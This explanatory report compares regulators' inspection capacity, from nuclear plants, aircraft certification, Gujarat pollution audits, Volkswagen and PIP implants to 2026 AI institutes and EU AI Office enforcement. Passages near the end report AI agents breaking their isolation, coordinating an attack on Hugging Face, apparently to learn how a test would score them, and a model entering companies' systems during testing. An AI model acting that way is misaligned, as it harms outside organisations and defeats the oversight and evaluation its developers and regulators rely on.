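Owners of American nuclear power plants carry out most of the tests themselves, but since the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own resident inspectors at the plants. For decades it has normally had at least two at each operating site. They can enter almost any part of the plant unannounced, watch a repair while the parts are still visible, and compare what operators do with what they write down. They move to another site after a fixed number of years, as the OCC's lead bank examiners do.

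The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on the firms it regulates. A new reactor therefore brings in fees as well as work, whereas the offshore regulator's budget did not grow with deepwater drilling. Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend, so fees do not guarantee enough staff.

Resident inspection is more practical when there are few sites. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants. Stationing two inspectors at each of the 3,000 facilities in the Gulf would have required 6,000 inspectors, more than 100 times as many as the agency had there. Many facilities were small and did not need full-time inspectors, but a regulator could have stationed them on the few dozen rigs drilling the riskiest wells.

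Inspectors can miss a problem even when they are on site. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors at the plant failed to recognise the warning signs. Their superiors were also reluctant to act. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection partly to limit the cost to its owner.

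### The skills a regulator cannot hand over

A regulator that delegates most checks needs far fewer people than the firm, but they must be able to decide for themselves what deserves attention. The FAA needed engineers who could read Boeing's description of MCAS, see that the system could now act in ordinary flight, and refuse to treat it as a minor change. Those engineers needed broad experience of how aircraft systems affect one another, because each of Boeing's documents covered only part of the danger. The FAA also needed human factors specialists to ask whether a pilot facing several alarms at once would really react in four seconds.

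The agency must also be able to repeat the most important analyses and tests, as well as some of its choosing that the designees passed without comment. If its engineers could not have done an analysis themselves, they will struggle to tell a careful finding from a careless one. Similarly, inspectors in a factory or on a rig must know the work well enough to arrive before it is covered.

Some of the skills a regulator needs are closer to an investigator's than an engineer's. Many of Boeing's designees felt under pressure, and some raised concerns inside the company that never reached the FAA. An official who can talk to designees in private, and protect them afterwards, may learn more from an hour's conversation than from many compliance reports.

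These abilities fade without practice, so an agency has to keep some certification work for its own staff even when the firm could do it faster. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers so that a staff shortage would never determine which checks it kept. By the time the FAA certified the MAX, it had handed over 79 of 91 tasks, and the engineers who might have argued for keeping more were also busy doing the remaining 12.

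## Independent testing and auditing in pollution control and medical devices

Boeing paid the salaries of the designees who approved its aircraft. A small regulator can instead require a third-party audit, a check by a body that is neither the regulator nor the firm, and so use experts it does not have to employ. But the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some of the same reasons as an employee to avoid reporting bad news. Two randomised experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a regulator changes those incentives and when it carries out more inspections itself.

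### Auditors who worked for the polluters

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. Its inspections seemed to be failing, so in 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Many of these plants had to hire a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the board. The rules looked strict, since audit teams needed scientific qualifications and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could also disqualify auditors who filed false reports and close plants that failed to submit an audit report.

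Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants all considered audit results unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The pollution control board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board ignored them.

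The researchers worked with the board on an experiment at 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random to stay under the old system. For the other half, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and a small profit.
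- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not audit plants of this kind themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups at that point. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. The dust readings come from boiler chimneys.

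| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though a remaining cluster of dust readings just below the limit suggests that some auditors still made numbers up. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest firms.

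About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary between plants. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the worst polluters made almost all the cuts and many of them remained over the limits.

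The board's use of penalties probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases. When they found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An accurate report therefore carried a much higher risk of a penalty for an extreme polluter than for a plant slightly over the limit.

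The average effect depends partly on a few plants that were very dirty under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also far above average. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

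### Twice as many inspections

At the same time, the board ran a second experiment that doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 plants received extra inspections and 479 were the comparison group. Each inspection team consisted of an environmental engineer and a scientist. The researchers required the board to allocate the extra inspections at random among the 481 plants, so its officials could not choose where to send them.

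Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that plants given extra inspections became only slightly more compliant. The board was about twice as likely to cite these plants for violations but no more likely to penalise them. In the notes to their published data, the researchers reject the explanation that the board was unwilling to punish anyone, because it often penalised extreme violators and followed up the extra inspections in the same way as its usual ones.

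Their explanation is that the board had already been aiming its limited visits at the worst polluters. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than these targeted ones, and extreme violations were the ones that led to serious penalties. Using a mathematical model fitted to the results, the researchers estimated that an inspection the board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. The experiment did not measure that ratio directly, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how the board chose plants and how the plants responded.

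This changes how to use the detection formula, p = (k/N) × d, because k/N applies only when the regulator picks what to review at random. Otherwise, k/N must be replaced by the chance that the regulator picks a particular firm. Suppose that 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and that an inspector who visits one always recognises it. A regulator that makes 20 random visits will reach two of the ten on average. If it has a fair idea of which plants to suspect, it might reach six with the same number of visits.

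Now suppose the regulator doubles its visits but has to send the extra 20 to plants drawn at random from all 100. On average, the extra visits will reach fewer than one extreme polluter that the regulator has not already visited. The number of extreme polluters reached rises from six to about seven, whereas under the original formula it would double.

The ratio of inspectors to firms can understate a well-informed regulator's strength against the worst offenders, and it exaggerates what additional inspectors will achieve without good information about which firms to inspect.

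Better targeting might still improve the results. Duflo and colleagues found that the board's information about pollution was poor and estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Simulations in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on American workplace inspections, suggest that inspectors could prevent 66% more injuries at the sites they visit, at no extra cost, by choosing sites where inspections would prevent the most injuries.

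A regulator that targets its inspections learns little about the firms it rarely visits, so a firm that appears compliant can go untargeted for years. Neither study tests this weakness, but it alone may justify a few random visits, even if most of them find nothing.

### Three diesel cars in California

For seven years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests while exceeding the limits on the road. Regulators almost always tested car exhausts in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, about 600,000 cars sold in the United States had software that ran the emissions controls during a test and shut them off in ordinary driving.

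Researchers exposed the problem by accident. Diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and the gap seemed smaller in the United States. According to Magzter's *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?*, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an environmental group, wanted to learn how carmakers had met the tougher American standards so that European buyers could have the same improvements. It hired the Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines and Emissions at West Virginia University, which mostly tested heavy-duty engines.

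The team tested three diesel cars between March and May 2013. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how the engineers installed portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them over set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three were also tested on rollers at an El Monte laboratory belonging to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator. CAFEE (2016), the university centre's own account, reports that the team had planned to work around West Virginia and northern Florida but moved to southern California to find cars.

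The cars performed as expected in CARB's laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

The project was cheap. Morgan (2015), in *West Virginia Engineer Presented VW Emissions Findings a Year Ago*, reports that a team of five did it for $50,000, while the New York Times' *Researchers Who Exposed VW Gain Little Reward From Success* (2016) gives the cost as $70,000. Volkswagen later agreed to a $15 billion settlement.

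In the formula's terms, regulators had a high k but a d close to zero. They would have learned nothing by testing ten times as many Volkswagens in the laboratory, because every car would have passed. The university team raised d by measuring the same gases outside the laboratory. It didn't need Volkswagen's help, because anyone could find the cars and measure what came out of the exhaust pipe.

But the team could not have explained its road results alone. Without the baseline from CARB's laboratory, high readings on the road might have meant that the cars were faulty or had never met the standard. Even with the baseline, the figures showed only that emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory. Explaining the difference required more tests, which CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carried out after seeing the results, and answers from Volkswagen, which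 had no obligation to give them to a university.

Volkswagen recalled cars in late 2014, but the EPA said this brought little improvement. The company admitted to the software only when the EPA and CARB refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale, according to Claims Journal (2015). Thiruvengadam (2019) dates the admission by its engineers to 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the university delivered its final report. CARB and the EPA could keep Volkswagen's new diesels off the market, whereas the university and the ICCT could only publish their findings.

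Regulators cannot count on this kind of help. The ICCT paid for the tests because it expected good news about American diesels, and the New York Times found that the researchers gained little from their success. The university centre had also found excess pollution from trucks about two decades earlier, according to Fox Business' *Exposing emissions problems not new for West Virginia University team*. Road tests were therefore not new, and regulators with their own laboratories could have made them routine for cars.

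### A certifier with no duty to look at the implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). The implants had European safety certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German company.

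European governments left the approval of such devices to "notified bodies", organisations that checked whether a manufacturer met the EU's requirements. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) explains that PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, the procedures it followed to control production. A factory can have good written procedures and still use the wrong material.

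Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud from PIP's delivery notes and invoices, according to Taylor Wessing (2017). If she was right, an auditor could have caught it by comparing what PIP had bought with what it claimed to use, without any knowledge of silicone chemistry. She also argued that unannounced visits and product tests could have exposed PIP.

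In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law had placed no general duty on certifiers to do any of these things. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, but a certifier that never tested the implants or read the invoices was unlikely to find such evidence. The court also held that certifiers exist to protect patients (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*), but it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim compensation from them.

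Those courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while the German courts that had heard such cases by then found for the company, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Another French court overturned the Toulon ruling in 2015, but litigation in France continued. The possibility of having to compensate thousands of patients gives a certifier a reason to be careful, but that reason is weak if nobody can predict whether a court will hold it liable.

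Unlike the auditors in Gujarat's old system, who reported false numbers, TÜV Rheinland may have done roughly what the rules required and believed what PIP told it. Its failure is therefore not clear evidence that a manufacturer's fees corrupt a certifier. The fees may have had an indirect effect, since a certifier that competes for clients has little reason to carry out checks that neither the client nor the law demands.

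Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, writes that the case heavily influenced the revision of EU law on medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in April 2017, requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples of their devices during those visits. National authorities must also review some of the notified bodies' assessments. Manufacturers still choose their notified body and pay its fees, so the law changed certifiers' duties far more than their incentive to please manufacturers.

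### Conditions for a reliable outside check

The Gujarat experiment gives the best evidence that it matters who picks and pays the auditor, but it introduced all its first-year changes together, so it cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. A fee from a central pool does not make an auditor independent if the plant can still dismiss it, and random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. In early 2015 the board adopted the experiment's design in its guidelines, according to Rongmon Deka, a researcher at the University of Chicago. The same conflict of interest later arose with devices that measure pollution continuously, because plants chose and paid the suppliers. The board found that these devices gave incorrect readings.

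Auditors that want to protect their reputations may be honest even when the firm they audit pays them. Duflo and colleagues think this is more likely where a few large auditors dominate the market, but they doubt that reputation is enough without public oversight, citing recent American experience. Random assignment has a drawback when clients are complicated, because each new auditor has to learn the business from scratch. The researchers suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, and legislators could do the same in audit laws for AI.

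Rechecks work only if a bad result costs the auditor enough. Collecting and analysing the samples for a plant in Gujarat cost an auditor around 20,000 rupees. If an auditor saves that money by inventing the readings, and the colleges recheck one audit in five, a false report stops being worthwhile when

0.2 × loss if caught ≥ 20,000 rupees.

The auditor has to stand to lose at least 100,000 rupees, more than twice the 45,000 fee, so refusing to pay for the false audit would not be enough. The auditor must also fear losing future work or, as in the second year, lower pay on all its audits. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the money mattered. But everyone in the new system became eligible at the same time, so the researchers could not compare auditors with and without a bonus. They also warn that the people who do the rechecks might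 eventually collude with the auditors.

A checker can do its job much better if it can measure the result without the firm's help. Outsiders could measure a Volkswagen's emissions on the road, and a laboratory could have tested the silicone in a PIP implant, but nobody had required the certifier to test it. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. Even an honest auditor would then record a misleadingly low pollution figure, which only an unannounced visit could correct. Who chooses and pays the auditor matters more when outsiders cannot measure the result, as with a bank's risk model, because few other people can notice if the auditor is wrong.

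Outside checks therefore reduce the number of inspectors a regulator needs, but the regulator itself must still assign the auditors, set their fees, organise the rechecks and make sure firms take part. About three in ten plants in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit report in a given year, under either system, and there are signs that these included especially dirty plants. The regulator must also be prepared to punish. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of the plants that took part in the audits, so owners had good reason to fear an honest report.

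## What AI institutes and regulators have compared with frontier developers

Gujarat's pollution board could send someone to measure the emissions from a plant's chimney and then cut off the plant's electricity. For frontier AI, different bodies handle testing and enforcement. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models but cannot make a developer change anything. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, can demand information and impose fines, but it has had those powers only since August 2026.

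| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Tests models and studies their risks | Tests models and helps industry write voluntary standards | Enforces EU rules for general-purpose models |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, order corrective measures and impose fines |
| Access to models | Before release, by cooperation with developers | By voluntary agreement | Legal right to access for evaluation |
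| Size | £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff (June 2026) | $10m to $11m (fiscal year 2026) | About 125 staff of all kinds (October 2026) |

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Britain's testers

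In addition to its annual budget, the AI Security Institute has priority access to computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. These are national facilities shared with other researchers, so their value is not comparable with a developer's annual spending on computing. The institute also awards more than £15 million in research grants.

The AI Security Institute's pay scales show what a government has to offer to hire technical specialists. Its job advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed in August 2026, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. For the most senior specialists, at the top of that range, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The post is also outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff.

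The institute has managed to recruit from the industry. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the Prime Minister on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The advert describes the work as helping a small team in government "move at the speed of billion-dollar AI companies". Comparing the institute's budget with a developer's total spending would exaggerate the gap, because most of that spending goes to building and selling models rather than checking them for danger. Control over the model and its records matters at least as much as money. A developer can run any test on its own model at any time and read every record of what it did, while the institute can test only what the developer agrees to show it, for as long as the developer agrees.

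### Money and independence at the American centre

Published figures for the American centre's budget differ. Members of the House of Representatives put it at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, in a letter that the campaign group ARI published as *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million, and the think tank IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million. An Associated Press report published by La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, uses the $10 million figure and compares it with its British counterpart's budget, which is about eight times as large.

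The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The same request would cut the budget of NIST, the centre's parent agency, by 28%, even without counting the projects that members of Congress had added to the previous budget.

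The centre has staffing problems as well as money problems. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since. Other staff have left too.

In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked them to let the centre publish as far as possible. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that a Chinese company released a week after the first reports of the ban, so the centre did not stop publishing entirely.

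Some of the testing has moved elsewhere. An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results. Budd acknowledged that the NSA has deep expertise in cybersecurity, so the American government as a whole may now be better at this kind of testing than the centre was alone. But customers, state officials and foreign regulators cannot use secret results to check a developer's claims. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not check whether developers were following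 it.

The centre has also become less independent. In October The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which contains NIST. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked staff at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials there could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think proximity to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but even a larger centre would be of limited use for enforcing standards if officials could quietly alter its findings.

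### Europe's enforcer

About 125 people work at the EU's AI Office, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks that is nowhere near enough. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also thinks the office needs far more people and technical expertise.

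The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That number is not directly comparable with the AI Office's staff of 125, because the office also checks how developers comply with copyright rules and supervises some AI systems that developers build on their own models or that very large online platforms and search engines use. The number of its staff who can judge a frontier model's safety must therefore be well below 125.

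The office can draw on outside expertise. A scientific panel advises the office, and one of its members, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the British institute's advisory board. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, to support its testing of models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes Abate's expertise in the safety, verification and control of AI systems.

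The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from whistleblowers and from companies that build products on other developers' models. With a tip from an engineer inside a company, the office could learn which of a developer's many documents to request, using almost no staff time. Whether engineers will use the channel is unknown.

### The standards that exist

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks large enough to affect society as a whole. They must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, have outside experts test it, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, these duties are mainly management-based.

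The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* names OpenAI and Anthropic among them. The code is the closest thing to a common safety standard for frontier models that a regulator with the power to fine can use.

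Europe's formal standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are separately writing harmonised standards. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. These standards matter most for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide whom to hire. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for such systems, partly because the standards were not ready. The rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. The delay does not affect frontier developers' duties.

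Developers' own safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are the most specific documents about frontier models, but they differ from company to company.

### Why formal bodies are slow at the frontier

A standards body could in principle replace these private frameworks with one shared text. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) examined how well that would work by interviewing 50 experts, including standards writers, people from rival organisations, and people in government and business who have to apply the standards. The interviews focused on fairness in large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

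The experts respected established bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for their careful procedures and wide membership. Their most obvious weakness was speed. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and had moved on to GPT-6 Astra by September. A committee that started work on a test method on the day of the February release would publish it in August 2027 at the earliest.

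ISO has faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval. These are still slow compared with AI development, and they leave less time to notice if a company has written the text to suit itself. Efforts to involve more people have slowed the work, because newcomers who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

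Money also affects who writes a standard. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people well to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Each country has one vote, but a multinational company can place its experts on several national committees. OpenAI and several other AI developers, by contrast, were largely absent. They can sell a chatbot without a common standard, whereas the makers of internet equipment needed one for their products to work together.

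Fairness raises a further difficulty because countries disagree about what it means. American discrimination law uses a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said applying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. Engineers on a committee have no good way to settle such a disagreement.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should write standards for settled, "trailing-edge" issues and leave "leading-edge" technical details to faster organisations. For instance, a formal standard could require a developer to evaluate its model for dangerous capabilities and record how it did so. A separate specification, easier to revise, would name the tests. Shipping containers don't need a separate specification, because dimensions and strength requirements are enough to build and check one.

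They considered and rejected letting newer organisations take over completely, as happened with the internet. Companies adopted internet standards because they benefited from them, but a safety standard mostly protects other people. Companies therefore have less reason to agree on a demanding one unless a government pushes them, and governments already rely on the formal bodies.

Fairness is an imperfect test case for the wider conclusion because it is a much more political question than whether a model can break into a computer network. Disagreements over values might therefore delay a cyber standard less. Roberts and Ziosi say that their case is not meant to represent all of AI. The finding about speed should apply best to other AI standards, because ISO's timetable does not depend on the subject.

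Their division of labour could also leave regulators with only the standards for management procedures. Compliance with these is easier to certify, but the certificate may provide little information about the product, as in the case of PIP breast implants. Regulators also need the detailed tests and people who can run them.

### Institutes as authors of tests

Government institutes are an obvious source of those tests. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives three reasons: they employ technical experts, already work with one another across borders, and can bring a country's companies and researchers together. Because they belong to governments, they also have more authority than a business consortium.

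The paper compares three groups in which institutes might write standards together. The ten like-minded countries and the EU that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024 could work quickly and with plenty of expertise, but other countries might not accept their standards. A group that included both the United States and China would be slower but well suited to basic rules, such as how to respond to an incident. A worldwide group like ISO's committee on AI would have the most legitimacy, but it would be the slowest and, in the paper's judgement, have the least expertise. On this view, the small group should set safety thresholds for frontier models.

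The plan assumes that the American institute wants a shared result. NIST now tasks the institute with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and with helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. European officials would have reason to hesitate before enforcing a threshold that came from the institute. Roberts and Ziosi also found that links between the institutes and the formal standards bodies were weak.

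In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a test it developed with the American centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale AI tried it on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model reached about 67%. Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and answered it anyway.

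Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, which makes the test more useful to a government than a public one. To turn a benchmark into a standard, someone still has to decide which score is unacceptable and what the developer must then do. The first benchmark appeared about 20 months after Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, which is longer than the fastest ISO standard took.

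### What outsiders could check in 2026

The British institute's cyber team counts its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview among its main achievements. The team tests models before release and builds its own simulated networks for them to attack, so it does not have to rely on a developer's choice of test environment. It also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the most capable ones.

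European officials had much more difficulty getting access to the same family of models. The American government had tightly restricted the release of Mythos abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months before it could test the model, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The AI Office's right of access binds the developer but does not oblige the American government to let a model leave the country.

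The American centre could evaluate Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai without either company's permission because their weights are open. It found significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models. Outsiders can examine the weights of some Chinese models more freely than those of the leading American ones.

The most detailed outside account of a frontier developer's own tests followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the attack in August 2026. It reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, copies of a model that act on their own, had exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

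In this one incident at one company, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An official who spent one minute on each would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 40-hour weeks, to read them all. A regulator with a few dozen specialists would need software, probably other AI models, to search such records, and someone able to judge whether the search had missed anything.

Checking only the outcome of a task would not be enough. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake along the way. A tester will discover the mistake only by checking every step, and for an internal test, the developer holds the record of those steps. Developers can also limit what independent evaluators see or stop using them, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting such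 evaluators' work.

### Four months of European enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The largest fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. If it expected a one-in-ten chance of paying the full amount, the fine would deter a breach worth up to €60 million.

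The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

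A small staff can handle requests of this kind, but the difficult work starts when the answers arrive. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation, but it needs people who understand the model to do so.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Mondaq nevertheless describes requests to model developers as legally binding. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU, found that the office had been very cooperative before August and now expected companies to have their documents ready.

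In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Punto Informatico reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had attacked outside organisations. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), however, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission always starts with requests and could open investigations later. She said the companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. On 6 November, it had sent both companies specific questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe.

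Virkkunen's explanation for the new questions shows how little the office could see. The companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but the reports did not give her an overall picture, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A developer cannot report what it does not know, and the probability of detecting an incident that nobody at the company has noticed may be close to zero.

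The AI Act's scope is also uncertain. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that it does not cover research, development and testing, which is when the agents escaped. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports similar doubts among legal experts and describes another case in which a Google model entered the systems of three companies during a test. A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. If a developer challenges that interpretation, a court will have to decide.

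An EU official told AFP anonymously that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Earlier fines under other EU laws had already angered Washington. Press reports up to early December 2026 mention no fine or binding order against a developer of a general-purpose model. Four months is a short time for such a complex case, so the absence of a penalty is weak evidence that the office lacks the ability or will to act.

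The AI Office's workload grew again on 2 December, when an EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect. The office shares enforcement with national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), and breaches can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

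## Whether the banking evidence applies to frontier AI

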